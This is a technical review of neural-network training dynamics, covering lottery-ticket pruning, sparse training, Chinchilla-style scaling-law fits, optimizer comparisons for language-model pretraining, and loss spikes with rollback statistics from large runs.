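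Near the end of a channel, the loss exceeds its limit by an amount proportional to ε². Halving ε doubles the output weights, cuts the excess loss to a quarter, and quadruples the sharpness, which is the largest curvature of the loss. Gradient descent with step size η is stable only while the sharpness is below 2/η, so the smallest ε it can reach is proportional to √η. In an example with four weights, the lowest loss lay at the infinitely distant end of a channel. SGD and Adam easily found the channel's entrance but soon stalled there, so the runs looked as if they had reached an ordinary flat minimum.

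Martinelli and colleagues trained 4,420 small networks from random starts and found channels for every data set, more often when the target function was rough. The final losses in channels were similar to those at ordinary minima. Most of the targets were not teacher networks, so the lowest possible loss was unknown, and ending in a channel was not necessarily a failure to reach it. The evidence that the loss keeps falling along a channel to infinity is mainly numerical. Their solvers never stopped in a channel, but with ordinary amounts of computation they never got 1/ε above a few hundred.

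### From small teachers to natural tasks

The clearest results come from teachers with random or perpendicular weight vectors and at most a few dozen units, trained on normally distributed inputs with noiseless labels. Other teachers can be much harder to learn from. Livni and colleagues review results showing that, under cryptographic assumptions, no efficient algorithm can learn every small network with one hidden layer from its labels, even if the student is allowed to be larger or have a different design. Parity functions are a concrete example of a hard target that a small teacher can compute.

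Most experiments with teacher networks also measure the population loss, or use so much data that the training loss is almost equal to it. A network that can memorise a fixed training set can fit it without learning the rule behind the labels, so the bad minima in Safran and Shamir's experiment are not evidence that gradient descent will get stuck when training such a network.

Natural tasks have no known teacher network. For example, nobody knows the smallest network that labels photographs correctly, so nobody knows how many spare units an image classifier has. Pruning is a partial substitute for a known teacher, because removing weights from a trained network can leave a much smaller network that is known to have a good solution.

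## Lottery tickets and the difficulty of training small networks

Pruning can often remove more than 90 per cent of a trained network's weights without harming its accuracy. But when researchers first tried training the remaining weights from a random start, gradient descent usually found a less accurate setting. In 2018 a simple change to the starting weights made many of these small networks trainable. Later work on when this change succeeds helps explain what the removed weights contribute.

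### How to find a winning ticket

The procedure of Frankle and Carbin (2018), in *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, has five steps:

1. Give a full-sized network random starting weights and save a copy of them.
2. Train the network.
3. Set the smallest trained weights to zero permanently, for example 20 per cent of those in each layer.
4. Return every other weight to its saved starting value.
5. Train this sparser network, then repeat from step 3.

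A mask records which weights remain after pruning. The sparse network is a winning ticket if, trained alone from its original starting weights, it matches the full network's test accuracy in no more training steps than the full network. The lottery ticket hypothesis is that every large, randomly initialized network contains a winning ticket.

On MNIST, Frankle and Carbin used a plain network with 266,000 weights. With 21 per cent of the weights left, it reached its lowest validation loss (the loss on held-out examples) 38 per cent sooner than the full network. Test accuracy peaked when 13.5 per cent were left and fell back to the full network's level at 3.6 per cent, or about 9,600 weights. On CIFAR-10, they pruned three convolutional networks of 1.7 to 4.3 million weights, and the tickets had higher test accuracy than the full networks until only about 2 per cent of the weights were left.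 The method doesn't save computation, because reaching 3.6 per cent takes about 15 rounds of training. Pruning in a single round takes less computation but produces larger tickets.

As a control, Frankle and Carbin kept the mask and drew fresh random weights. On MNIST, with 21 per cent of the weights left, the control took 2.5 times as long as the ticket to reach its lowest validation loss and was half a percentage point less accurate. The control's accuracy fell below the full network's at about this size, while the ticket's did so only when about 3 per cent of the weights were left.

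The tickets' weights moved further during training than the weights that pruning removed, so their starting values were not simply close to their final ones. The starting values also didn't need to be exact. When Frankle and Carbin added random noise three times as large as the usual spread of starting weights, the tickets still did better than the control.

### Training accuracy and test accuracy

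These comparisons mostly concern test accuracy, and the control does much better on the training set. On MNIST, every network that kept at least 5 per cent of its weights reached 100 per cent training accuracy, even when it started from new random weights. At those sizes, the new starting weights only slowed training and lowered test accuracy.

The tickets reached about 100 per cent training accuracy with as little as 2 per cent of the weights, or about 5,300. A network this small can't fit arbitrary labels, because its weights hold about 170,000 bits when stored as 32-bit numbers, and random labels for 60,000 images in ten classes contain about 199,000. Gradient descent can therefore fit real data with a network that isn't overparameterized, given a suitable mask and starting weights.

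### Larger networks

The procedure was less reliable on larger networks. On VGG-19, an image network with 20 million weights, Frankle and Carbin found no winning tickets at the usual learning rate of 0.1, and the original starting weights were no better than new random ones. When they raised the learning rate gradually over the first 10,000 steps, they found winning tickets with as little as 1.5 per cent of the weights.

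Liu, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Rethinking the Value of Network Pruning*, also traced the ticket's advantage to the learning rate. They removed 80 per cent of the weights, in a single round, from a ResNet-50 (a 50-layer residual network) trained on CIFAR-10. At a learning rate of 0.01, the original starting weights gave a test accuracy of 90.9 per cent and new random weights gave 89.7. At 0.1, the accuracies were 91.8 and 91.7 per cent, so both networks improved and the advantage almost disappeared. When they removed whole channels instead of individual weights, new random weights did as well as the original ones at both learning rates.

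On ImageNet, networks with individual weights removed were usually less accurate when retrained from new random weights than when they kept their trained weights. A ResNet-50 with 60 per cent of its convolutional weights removed reached 74.9 per cent accuracy from new random weights, even with extra training, but 76.1 per cent when it kept its trained weights and trained a little longer.

Part of the disagreement comes from how much each group pruned. Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, found that VGG-16 matched its full accuracy even after random pruning, as long as more than 16.8 per cent of its weights remained. Below that level, only masks from the ticket procedure matched full accuracy, and below 1.2 per cent nothing they tried did. Successful training from fresh weights above 16.8 per cent is therefore weak evidence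 about whether it would work in sparser networks.

Returning the remaining weights to their values from shortly after the start of training, rather than to their original values, extends the procedure to larger networks. A pruned ResNet-50 on ImageNet reached 73.7 per cent accuracy from its original starting weights and 73.4 per cent from new random ones, both well below the full network. Rewinding to epoch 5, about 5.5 per cent of the way through training, matched the full network's accuracy. Smaller networks on CIFAR-10 needed weights from 1 to 2 per cent of the way through.

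To find out what changes in this early period, Frankle and colleagues trained two copies of a network from the same weights, but randomly ordered the examples and altered the images differently for each copy. They called the network stable if the error rose by less than two percentage points along the straight line between the two sets of final weights. At high sparsity, the pruned networks matched the full network's accuracy only when they were stable, and the larger pruned networks became stable at about the same point in training from which rewinding worked. This is a correlation, and they do not show that stability causes the higher accuracy.

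The sparse ResNet-20 and VGG-16 could also reach zero training error when rewound to the later weights, but not when rewound to the original ones. Gradient descent therefore seems to miss a solution from an ordinary start, but the comparison is imperfect. The procedure produces a different mask for each rewinding point, so the networks that succeeded were not exactly the ones that had failed.

### A lower training loss that sparse training misses

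In *The Difficulty of Training Sparse Neural Networks*, Evci, Pedregosa and colleagues (2019) avoided this weakness by holding the mask fixed and measuring the training loss. They trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, gradually removing 80 to 98 per cent of its weights. They then trained networks with the resulting mask from the start, using either the original starting weights or fresh ones. Both kinds of network ended at a clearly higher training loss than the pruned network, even though they could represent the same solution.

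Along the straight line from either sparse start to the pruned solution, the training loss fell all the way, so a barrier around the starting point doesn't explain the difficulty. But the direction of steepest descent need not follow that line, and gradient descent reached a worse solution.

Evci and colleagues then looked for a path from the worse solution to the better one. On the straight line between them, the loss rose as high as that of an untrained network. They used gradient training to find a curved path with as low a loss as possible. When the curve could change only the weights in the mask, some barrier always remained. When it could also change the removed weights, they consistently found a path along which the loss fell almost all the way.

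This suggests that the sparse run had stopped at or near a bad local minimum, and that the missing weights would have let it escape. It isn't proof, because a more complicated path within the mask might exist, and Evci and colleagues did not verify a local minimum as rigorously as Safran and Shamir did for small student networks. Still, this is the most direct evidence from a natural task that gradient descent can fail to reach a lower training loss that is known to exist.

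In another experiment, the same weights started at zero but could change during training. The network reached about 76 per cent test accuracy, the same as with ordinary training, even when 98 per cent of its weights started at zero. The difficulty therefore comes from keeping these weights at zero throughout training, not from starting them there.

### Signs and the order of the units

A ticket's starting weights matter mainly for their signs. In *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets*, Zhou, Lan and colleagues (2019) kept the masks of small MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks but replaced the starting values with fresh random ones, shuffled ones, or a single constant size per layer. In all three cases, the networks trained about as well as the original ticket if the weights kept their original signs, but did worse if the signs were random. Zhou and colleagues suggest that gradient descent has trouble moving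 a weight through zero.

In larger networks, the useful signs are those that training produces. Gadhikar, Jacobs and colleagues (2025) studied three methods that remove 90 per cent of a ResNet-50's weights while it trains on ImageNet in *Sign-In to the Lottery*. AC/DC alternates between training all the weights and training a sparse subset, RiGL uses gradients to decide which missing connections to restore, and STR gradually pushes small weights to zero. The researchers then retrained the network from the start with each method's final mask, using different combinations of initial weight signs and sizes. The table gives the test accuracies in per cent.

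| Starting weights | AC/DC | RiGL | STR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original run, for comparison | 74.68 | 73.75 | 73.65 |
| Final signs, random sizes | 74.88 | 73.74 | 73.77 |
| Final sizes, random signs | 70.94 | 72.40 | 68.35 |
| Random signs and sizes | 70.6 | 71.89 | 68.38 |

The final signs recovered the whole result, while the final sizes added little or nothing. About half of the signs had changed since the start of the original run, as expected if the starting signs were irrelevant. Most of these changes came in the first ten epochs, and the signs from epoch 10 were enough to come within two points of the original run. This may be why rewinding large networks to the start fails but rewinding them to a slightly later point works.

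A mask also depends on the order of the hidden units. A unit that detects a pattern may be fifth in one run and ninetieth in another, so a mask from the first run can remove the wrong connections in the second. Adnan, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Training from Random Initialization*, trained two full networks, matched their units by how similarly they responded to the training images, and reordered the first network's mask to fit the second. The reordered mask led to better test accuracy than the original, especially at high sparsity. The matching was more accurate in wider networks. But the second network still had to start from weights saved early in its own training, and neither the reordered mask nor an ordinary ticket did well from random weights.

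Tickets may therefore work because the mask and the starting weights carry information from the full network's training. *Gradient Flow in Sparse Neural Networks and How Lottery Tickets Win* (Evci, Ioannou and colleagues, 2020) concludes that tickets succeed by relearning the solution that pruning had already found. If so, a ticket's success is weak evidence that gradient descent could find such a solution unless the full network had been trained first.

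### Good subnetworks without training

Masking an untrained network, which means removing some of its weights, can raise its accuracy well above chance. Zhou and colleagues removed weights from randomly initialized networks based on what had happened to those weights in a training run, and set the rest to a constant size, keeping their original signs. Without further training, the best of these networks correctly classified 86 per cent of MNIST test images and 41 per cent of CIFAR-10 test images, compared with 10 per cent for guessing.

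Malach, Yehudai and colleagues (2020), in *Proving the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, proved that for any target ReLU network with suitably bounded weights, a large enough random network very probably contains a subnetwork that approximates it. If the target has l layers, a random network with 2l layers and width polynomial in the target's size and in 1/ε is enough for the subnetwork's output to be within ε of the target's on every input of length at most 1. One can obtain the subnetwork by only deleting weights, and it has as many weights as the target, up to a constant factor.

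The proof builds each target weight from two random hidden units. Suppose the target multiplies an input x by 0.3. Since 0.3x = max(0.3x, 0) − max(−0.3x, 0), one unit for each term is enough. The first needs a positive input weight and a positive output weight with a product close to 0.3, and the second needs two negative weights with the same product. If all weights are uniform between −1 and 1 and the product may be off by up to 0.01, about one random unit in 166 meets each requirement. Among 1,000 random units, the chance of finding both is above 99 per cent. The construction deletes the other connections and repeats this for every weight in the target.

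The theorem guarantees that the subnetwork exists but gives no efficient way to find it from data. The construction requires the target's weights, which are unknown in a real task. Malach and colleagues also show that, under standard hardness assumptions, no efficient algorithm can find the best subnetwork for every data distribution, because such an algorithm would also solve the hard problem of learning small networks.

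Gradient descent adjusts the weights and doesn't search over deletions, so the theorem has no direct bearing on where it ends up. For example, a large enough random network contains a subnetwork that, after rescaling, computes the parity of 30 bits almost exactly, yet gradient descent on ordinary networks fails to learn parities of this size.

### Why the removed weights help

Frankle and Carbin conjectured that SGD finds a well-initialized subnetwork and trains it. A larger network would then be easier to train because it contains more subnetworks, so one of them is more likely to have good starting weights. They did not test this conjecture, and later results fit it poorly for larger networks, where the original starting weights are little better than new random ones and half of the weights change sign during training.

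The extra weights may instead help during training by allowing other weights to change sign. Suppose a network with one hidden unit computes a·max(wx, 0), the labels are max(x, 0), and x has a standard normal distribution. If training starts at a = −0.5 and w = 0.5, the output weight a has to become positive. But gradient flow keeps a² − w² constant, in this case at zero, so a can approach zero only if w does too. Both weights shrink, the gradient vanishes, and the network ends up outputting zero on every input.

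If the network has a second, independent input that has no effect on the label, and its weight also starts at 0.5, the constant quantity becomes a² − w₁² − w₂² = −0.25, so the two input weights can't both reach zero. The output weight passes through zero and becomes positive, and training reaches the exact solution. In that solution w₂ is zero, so pruning would remove it, although training would have failed without it.

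Gadhikar and colleagues cite a proof of this kind of failure for a sparse network with one hidden unit. They tried to make sign changes easier without adding connections by writing each weight as the product of two trainable numbers and periodically rebalancing them. This significantly improved sparse training from scratch, but it performed worse than methods that begin with a full network. They also report a proof that no such rewriting of the weights can fully replace the sign changes that full-network training allows.

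These experiments all used image classifiers, so they are only indirect evidence about language models. In those classifiers, gradient descent often failed to find a good solution even when the network had enough weights to represent one. Some of the weights in a large network seem to be needed only during training, like the one or two extra units that let most of the student networks train successfully.

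## The training loss that language models reach

Most convergence proofs assume a network that sees a fixed training set many times and has enough weights to fit all of it. Pretraining, the first stage in which a language model learns to predict the next token of a large body of text, usually meets neither condition. It ends with a loss well above zero, and nobody knows how much better values for the same weights would lower it.

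### One pass through more text than the weights can hold

*K2-Horizon* (2026), a technical report, describes six open language models. Four of them have between 5 and 37 billion weights, and each of these four trained on 21.9 trillion tokens from a corpus of about 22 trillion. The 9-billion-weight model therefore trained on about 2,400 tokens per weight. Even if it stored 3.6 bits per weight, the amount Morris and colleagues measured on random strings, it would store only 0.0015 bits per training token, so memorisation could hardly lower its average loss.

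These runs make roughly one pass through the corpus. Some text still recurs, because web pages duplicate one another and engineers sometimes include high-quality documents more than once, as Min (2026) points out in *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining*. Where the text is new, the loss on each batch estimates the population loss, which cannot fall below the entropy of the source. For the K2-Horizon models, the source is a mixture that includes about 10 trillion tokens of synthetic text, so its entropy may differ from that of human writing.

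The training method also differs from the one in most of the proofs. The models are trained on cross-entropy loss in minibatches with AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay. A run ends after a planned number of steps, 1.1 million for these four models, whether or not the loss is still falling.

### A formula for the final loss

In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) summarised the final losses of many training runs with the formula

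L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β,

where N is the number of weights and D the number of training tokens. The second term shrinks as the model grows and the third as the data grow. E, the irreducible loss, is what would remain if both were infinite. Hoffmann and colleagues used the formula to divide a fixed amount of computation between a larger model and more data, and it now usually goes by the name of the model they built with it, Chinchilla.

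*Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, refitted the formula to 240 of the original data points and got different constants. To measure the uncertainty, it repeated the fit on 4,000 random resamples of the data. The differences were statistically significant for E and β but not for A, B and α.

| Fit | E | A | B | α | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 2022 | 1.69 | 406.4 | 410.7 | 0.339 | 0.285 |
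| Replication, 2024 | 1.82 | 482.0 | 2,085 | 0.348 | 0.366 |

Chinchilla had 70 billion weights and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. For a run of that size, the original constants predict a loss of 1.92 nats per token, of which 0.23 lies above E. The refitted constants predict 1.97, of which 0.16 lies above E. The two predicted losses are nearly equal, but the reducible part is almost a third smaller with the refitted constants.

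Later work found similar weaknesses. *Skaling* (2026) reports that runs in the middle of the range barely constrain E, because the other constants can compensate for a wrong value. It instead fits the differences in loss between pairs of runs, which cancels E, and then estimates E separately. This removed much of the formula's error on larger runs. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) fitted the losses of six models of different sizes trained on the same 300 billion tokens, and found that leaving out the constant term changed the fitted exponent by nearly a factor of two.

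*Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that the formula fitted the original data well, but its predictions for larger runs got worse as the gap in computation between them and the original runs widened. The formula is also only one of several in use, as *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) acknowledges, and another can imply a different floor.

### What the irreducible loss includes

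Papers commonly equate E with the entropy of natural text, as *Active Budget Allocation for Efficient Scaling Law Estimation via Surrogate-Guided Pruning* (2026) does. That would be correct if, in the limit of infinite model size and data, training found the best weights and those weights predicted the text as well as anything could. The fit tests neither assumption. E is an extrapolation to that limit, which no run can reach, and it also depends on how the tokenizer divides the text, because the loss is averaged per token.

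The formula has no separate term for imperfect optimization, so no one can tell from its fitted constants how far training ended above the lowest loss a network could achieve. If every run ended 0.05 nats above its lowest achievable loss, the fitted E would be 0.05 too high and the formula would match the data just as well. If the gap instead shrank as models grew, the fit would include it in A/N^α.

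Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) show in *Pre-training under infinite compute* that such a limit depends on the training procedure. They kept the data at 200 million tokens and extrapolated the held-out loss to infinitely large models. In the formula of Hoffmann and colleagues, this limit is E + B/D^β, which depends only on the data. With well-tuned settings, the extrapolated loss was 3.43 nats. They then averaged the predictions of several separately trained models of 300 million weights and extrapolated to infinitely many models, which gave 3.34 nats, or 3.27 with settings chosen for averaging. The text was the same in all three cases, so at least the two higher limits were not its entropy.

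### Comparing optimizers on the same model and data

Direct evidence of unfinished optimization has to come from runs that train the same model on the same data in different ways. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, compared AdamW with ten other optimizers on models of 130 million to 1.2 billion weights. They tuned each optimizer separately, changing one setting at a time and keeping a change if it lowered the held-out loss by more than 0.003. They expressed the results as speedups, where 1.3 means that AdamW would need 1.3 times as many tokens to reach the same loss.

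No optimizer had more than a 1.4-times speedup over AdamW. The fastest were Muon, Soap and Kron, which multiply the gradient by matrices, whereas AdamW rescales each entry separately. Muon turns the averaged gradient of a weight matrix into a matrix whose singular values are all about equal, so the weights move about as far in directions where the gradient is weak as in directions where it is strong. The speedup from Muon and Soap shrank to about 1.1 times for models with 1.2 billion weights, and an extrapolation suggested that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion.

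Earlier papers often claimed twofold speedups over AdamW. Wen and colleagues trace many of these claims to poor tuning of AdamW. On a model with 100 million weights, changing only the learning rate in a widely copied recipe made AdamW up to twice as fast. On another small model, adjusting the batch size and the warmup (the initial period when the learning rate rises) lowered AdamW's loss from 3.298 to 3.263.

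Changing the optimizer can have a similar effect. In *Optimizer-Model Consistency*, Liu, Wang and Zhang (2026) pretrained GPT-2, a small language model, and got a held-out loss of 3.010 with AdamW and 2.974 with Muon. The difference of 0.036 nats means the model trained with Muon gave the correct tokens about 3.7 per cent more probability, as a geometric average.

The measured gaps are even smaller for larger models. Wen and colleagues trained their 1.2-billion-weight model on up to 193 billion tokens. By the refitted formula, 1.1 times as much data would lower the loss at that point by about 0.005 nats. The conversion is rough because the text and tokenizer were different.

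### Slow progress can look like a bad minimum

SGD can match Adam on language models, despite its reputation for failing on them. *Is your batch size the problem?* (Srećković, Geiping and Orvieto, 2025) compared the two on a model with 160 million weights and a budget of 1.3 billion tokens. Both optimizers were tuned, and SGD used momentum, which averages recent gradients. SGD matched Adam with batches of 64 sequences but did much worse with batches of 1,024. Training with the larger batches takes only one sixteenth as many steps, so SGD may have done worse because it had too few steps, not because it got stuck somewhere Adam does not.

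They then varied the number of steps at a fixed batch size. The gap shrank as training continued, and with small batches SGD eventually overtook Adam. SGD also overtook Adam in a model with a billion weights, after 850,000 steps with batches of 16. SGD's high loss in ordinary large-batch training therefore seems to come mostly from slow progress. Large batches give more accurate gradients, which help Adam make more progress per step but help SGD little.

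In any comparison at a fixed budget, one optimizer may end with a higher loss than another because it is slower or because it is converging to a worse solution, and the final losses alone don't show which.

### Why a better result does not locate the minimum

If another run reaches a lower loss with the same network and data, the earlier run did not reach the minimum. In the GPT-2 comparison, some weights have a loss of 2.974, so the AdamW run ended at least 0.036 above the minimum, ignoring sampling error in the held-out text. The minimum could still be 2.97 or 2.5, because each improvement lowers only the upper limit on it. The only general lower limit is the entropy of the text, which is unknown, whereas in teacher-student experiments the minimum is known to be zero.

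Different optimizers can reach similar losses without being near the global minimum. In experiments by Wen and colleagues, Muon, Soap and Kron reached similar losses when the models trained on a lot of data. They might have been close to the best loss the network could achieve, but all three rely on the same gradients, so they could also have failed in the same way. For example, different gradient methods could all stay at chance on the parity of 30 bits, although an exact solution exists.

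Two runs with nearly the same loss can also end at quite different solutions. Liu and colleagues evaluated their two GPT-2 models on text unlike the pretraining data. The model trained with Muon had a loss 0.25 nats lower on instructions, 0.31 lower on mathematics and 0.26 lower on code, although the difference on the pretraining text was only 0.036. Wen and colleagues, however, found no gain on benchmark tasks from the better optimizers at 1.2 billion weights.

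### Lowering the learning rate at the end

Most runs reduce the learning rate towards the end, and the loss usually falls faster when they do. A model with one weight shows why. Suppose the loss is (h/2)w² and each gradient contains random noise with variance σ². The weight never settles at zero, because every step adds new noise. After many steps of size η, its variance is ησ²/(h(2 − ηh)), and the average excess loss is

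ησ²/(2(2 − ηh)), or about ησ²/4 when ηh is small.

Halving η therefore halves the excess loss, whatever the curvature h. A run with a constant learning rate can level off above a minimum even when it has in effect found that minimum. Averaging the weights from several points in the run also reduces the excess. The average of four independent points has a quarter of the variance and a quarter of the excess loss of a single point.

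Training for the larger K2-Horizon models used both methods. Pretraining ended at the highest learning rate, and the next stage started from an average of four or six late checkpoints (saved copies of the weights). The learning rate then fell to a tenth of its peak over about 1.1 trillion tokens. The data mixture changed at the same time, so the change in loss between the two stages doesn't isolate the effect of the learning rate.

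The late fall in loss can reverse the order of two runs. Wen and colleagues observed loss curves that crossed several times while the learning rate was falling. Kim and colleagues compared a run with ordinary weight decay and one with 16 times as much. The second run had the higher loss for much of training, but its loss dropped rapidly near the end and finished lower.

### Training for longer

In single-pass training, a longer run also uses more data. Doubling the tokens reduces the third term of the refitted formula by about 22 per cent, partly because of the extra text and partly because of the extra steps. Changing the batch size separates the two effects, because halving it doubles the number of steps on the same number of tokens.

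The K2-Horizon team compared batch sizes on three small models before choosing one for their largest model. They used the best of nine learning rates for each setting. Smaller batches reduced the final training loss by 2.7, 5.1 and 3.4 per cent, but the held-out loss fell by 1.1 per cent in the first model, rose by 0.1 per cent in the second and fell by 0.4 per cent in the third. The training losses are averages over recent steps, which cover fewer tokens when batches are smaller, and this may explain some of the disagreement. Small differences in reported training loss are therefore weak evidence of better optimization unless they also appear in the held-out loss.

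### Repeating the same text

A model that makes many passes through a small body of text has a fixed training set again, and its training and held-out losses can diverge. Kim and colleagues trained models of 150 million to 1.4 billion weights on 200 million tokens. The largest had seven weights per token, which is probably enough to memorise most of the text. In a model of 300 million weights with ordinary weight decay, the training loss fell with every increase in the number of passes, but the held-out loss eventually rose. Adding weights didn't solve the problem, and the model with 1.4 billion weights did worse on held-out text than the one with 600 million.

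The best weight decay was up to about 30 times the usual value, and with it the held-out loss fell steadily as the models grew. The best results on new text therefore came from settings that discouraged fitting the training data completely, and the best number of passes over the data was only 8 or 16.

Min repeated a billion tokens and found that smaller batches also delay the rise in held-out loss. The table gives the lowest held-out loss at two batch sizes, counted in sequences of 4,096 tokens, and the number of passes the best run took to reach it. The revised recipe regroups the documents into new sequences on every pass, uses the same matrix for reading and predicting tokens, and applies weight decay to it.

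| Weights | Loss, batches of 512 | Loss, batches of 64 | Passes, original recipe | Passes, revised recipe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 153 million | 3.416 | 3.332 | 112 | 240 |
| 474 million | 3.136 | 3.093 | 32 | 80 |
| 1.5 billion | 3.124 | 2.977 | 20 | 32 |

In the largest model, batches of 512 and batches of 16 both eventually gave a lower training loss than batches of 64 but a higher held-out loss. Min suggests that the noise in moderately small batches acts as a regularizer, and that the additional steps with very small batches lead to overfitting. Results from three different samples of text varied by at most a few thousandths of a nat, so chance doesn't explain the differences.

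These experiments select the point with the lowest held-out loss, where the training loss can still be falling, so they don't establish how close to zero it would get with more training. Training a language model with many weights per token is much closer to the conditions of the convergence proofs than ordinary pretraining is, but engineers have little reason to continue until the model fits all its training data.

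Time also limits how far training can go. Min extrapolated the results to a model with 70 billion weights trained repeatedly on the same 10 trillion tokens. Coming within 0.001 nats of its lowest held-out loss would take about 214 passes over the data, or 340 million steps, and about 22.6 years on 6,144 processors. Min describes this as an illustration, since the largest model in the experiments had 1.5 billion weights. Still, the estimate suggests that a run of practical length with repeated data could stop well before its held-out loss levels off.

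### Fine-tuning on a small data set

Fine-tuning continues the training of a pretrained model on a smaller dataset, such as worked mathematics problems or examples of good answers. The model often has far more weights than the dataset has tokens, so several passes can bring the training loss low. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned GPT-3 on human-written answers for 16 passes. The held-out loss started to rise after the first pass, but human raters preferred the answers of models that had trained for longer.

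Fine-tuning also changes which loss the weights minimise, and fitting the new examples better can worsen the fit to the old text. Liu and colleagues measured this trade-off for GPT-2 and Llama-2-7B. For the same performance on the new task, the models lost the least of their earlier learning when they were fine-tuned with the same optimizer as in pretraining. Models fine-tuned with SGD could also learn the new tasks reasonably well, but SGD raised GPT-2's loss on the pretraining text much more.

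Their explanation assumes that pretraining ends close to a local minimum. The slope of the pretraining loss is then nearly zero, and a small change Δ in the weights raises that loss by about ½ΔᵀHΔ, where H here is the matrix of second derivatives. The optimizer comparisons give reason to doubt this approximation for models whose training stops at a fixed budget. If the pretraining loss still has a noticeable slope, some small changes to the weights would lower the loss.

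## Loss spikes and divergence in large training runs

The training loss of a large language model sometimes jumps within a few steps, which is called a loss spike. The loss may then return to its earlier course, or it may stay high, in which case the run has diverged. Spikes are a different problem from ending at a bad minimum, because the loss rises above a level it had already reached.

### How a large step makes the loss jump

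Gradient descent can move away from a minimum it has almost reached. With step size η, each step multiplies the distance from the minimum along the sharpest direction by 1 − η × sharpness, so a minimum is stable only if its sharpness is below 2/η.

The two-weight loss from earlier sections, (w₁w₂ − 1)²/2, shows what happens above that threshold. Its sharpness at a minimum is w₁² + w₂², which is 6.41 at (2.5, 0.4). The threshold for a step size of 0.5 is 4. The table follows gradient descent from the nearby point (2.5, 0.41), with the error defined as w₁w₂ − 1.

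| Step | w₁ | w₂ | Error | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.50 | 0.41 | 0.025 | 0.0003 |
| 1 | 2.49 | 0.38 | −0.055 | 0.0015 |
| 2 | 2.51 | 0.45 | 0.121 | 0.0073 |
| 3 | 2.48 | 0.30 | −0.267 | 0.036 |
| 4 | 2.52 | 0.63 | 0.577 | 0.17 |
| 5 | 2.34 | −0.10 | −1.234 | 0.76 |
| 6 | 2.28 | 1.34 | 2.052 | 2.11 |
| 7 | 0.90 | −0.99 | −1.893 | 1.79 |
| 8 | −0.04 | −0.14 | −0.994 | 0.49 |
| 12 | −0.44 | −0.45 | −0.804 | 0.32 |
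| 17 | −1.00 | −1.00 | almost 0 | below 10⁻⁸ |

At first, each step multiplies the error by 1 − 0.5 × 6.41, or about −2.2, so the error grows and alternates in sign. The loss peaks at step 6. The weights then pass close to the saddle point at the origin and settle at a stable minimum near (−1, −1), where the sharpness is 2. With a step size of 0.25, the sharpness threshold would be 8 and the run would converge to the minimum next to its starting point.

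The run recovers because the oscillation reduces the imbalance w₁² − w₂². Each step multiplies the imbalance by exactly 1 − η²e², where e is the error, so tiny errors hardly affect it, but the large error at step 6 nearly removes it. At a minimum, the sharpness is the square root of (w₁² − w₂²)² + 4, so a smaller imbalance means a flatter minimum.

If the errors get too large, they increase the imbalance instead. Starting from (4, 0.26), where the loss is 0.0008, gradient descent with the same step size pushes the loss above 30,000 within four steps, and it never comes back down.

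### Training at the edge of stability

Cohen and co-authors reported in 2021 that when full-batch gradient descent trains ordinary networks, the sharpness rises early in training until it reaches the threshold 2/η, then hovers just above it. The loss then goes up and down from one step to the next but falls over longer periods. They named this regime the edge of stability. The convergence proofs for very wide networks assume steps small enough to avoid this regime.

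Min and colleagues describe two results of later theory, a self-stabilization mechanism and a bias towards flat minima. Self-stabilization lowers the sharpness S when the weights oscillate across a narrow valley in the loss. If the weights are displaced by x from the bottom of the valley, along its sharpest direction, the curvature adds about x²S/2 to the loss. Gradient descent lowers this term partly by moving along the valley towards smaller S. The displacement changes sign at every step, but x² stays positive, so the pushes towards lower sharpness add up. When S falls below 2/η, where η is the learning rate, the oscillation dies down and the sharpness can start rising again.

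Training can progress steadily even when sharpness is somewhat above the threshold of 2/η. In *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, Farid (2026) trained a small transformer and found that several eigenvalues were 5 to 14 per cent above 2/η, yet training did not diverge. The curvature along the direction in which the weights moved equalled 2/η.

Language models are trained with Adam, which rescales the gradient, so stability depends on the curvature after rescaling. Cohen and co-authors found in 2022 that this rescaled curvature also hovers around a threshold, which is 38/η for learning rate η and the usual momentum setting.

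Farid compares a loss spike to a ball thrown out of a stiff valley, which describes the two-weight run well. It is less certain that spikes in large models arise this way. Published records of their training mostly report the loss and the size of the gradient, so they don't show whether the sharpness crossed its threshold before a spike.

### The record of large runs

Google's PaLM, a model with 540 billion weights, had about 20 loss spikes during training in 2022, although the engineers limited the size of the gradient. Each time, they restarted from a checkpoint about 100 steps before the spike and skipped a few hundred batches. Meta's team published a logbook for its 2022 model OPT-175B. When the model's loss diverged, the team went back to an earlier checkpoint and lowered the learning rate.

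DeepSeek reported that its V3 model trained on 14.8 trillion tokens without any irrecoverable loss spikes or rollbacks. The run may still have had spikes that recovered by themselves.

*K2-V2* (2025), by the K2 Team at the Institute of Foundation Models, describes a model with 70 billion weights trained on about 12 trillion tokens. A monitor restarts the run if the lowest loss in a window of recent steps exceeds one threshold and the highest exceeds another. The first condition rules out brief jumps, and the second rules out plateaus that are only slightly raised. The vast majority of the spikes came in the first 40 per cent of training.

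The team used the same monitor design for *K2-Horizon*. Every 30 minutes, the monitor checked for ten consecutive steps with a loss above 0.97 and a peak above 1.2. To count spikes afterwards, the team used a relative measure, since a jump of 0.1 is more significant in a quiet run than in a noisy one. They flagged a spike when the loss was more than five typical fluctuations above its recent median, and considered it over once the loss stayed within two typical fluctuations of the median for three steps.

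The table gives their counts. A rollback here means returning to a checkpoint earlier than the latest one. The sizes in the model names exclude the embedding and output weights, so the 7B model has 9 billion weights in total.

| Run | Spike episodes in the final run | Episodes on discarded branches | Rollbacks | Share of episodes in the first 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9B | 65 | 2 | 3 | 91% |
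| 3.7B | 225 | 1 | 1 | 46% |
| 7B | 403 | 106 | 43 | 43% |
| 32B | 100 | 5 | 13 | 52% |
| 36B | 30 | 3 | 5 | 67% |
| 375B, first phase | 83 | 184 | 29 | 49% |
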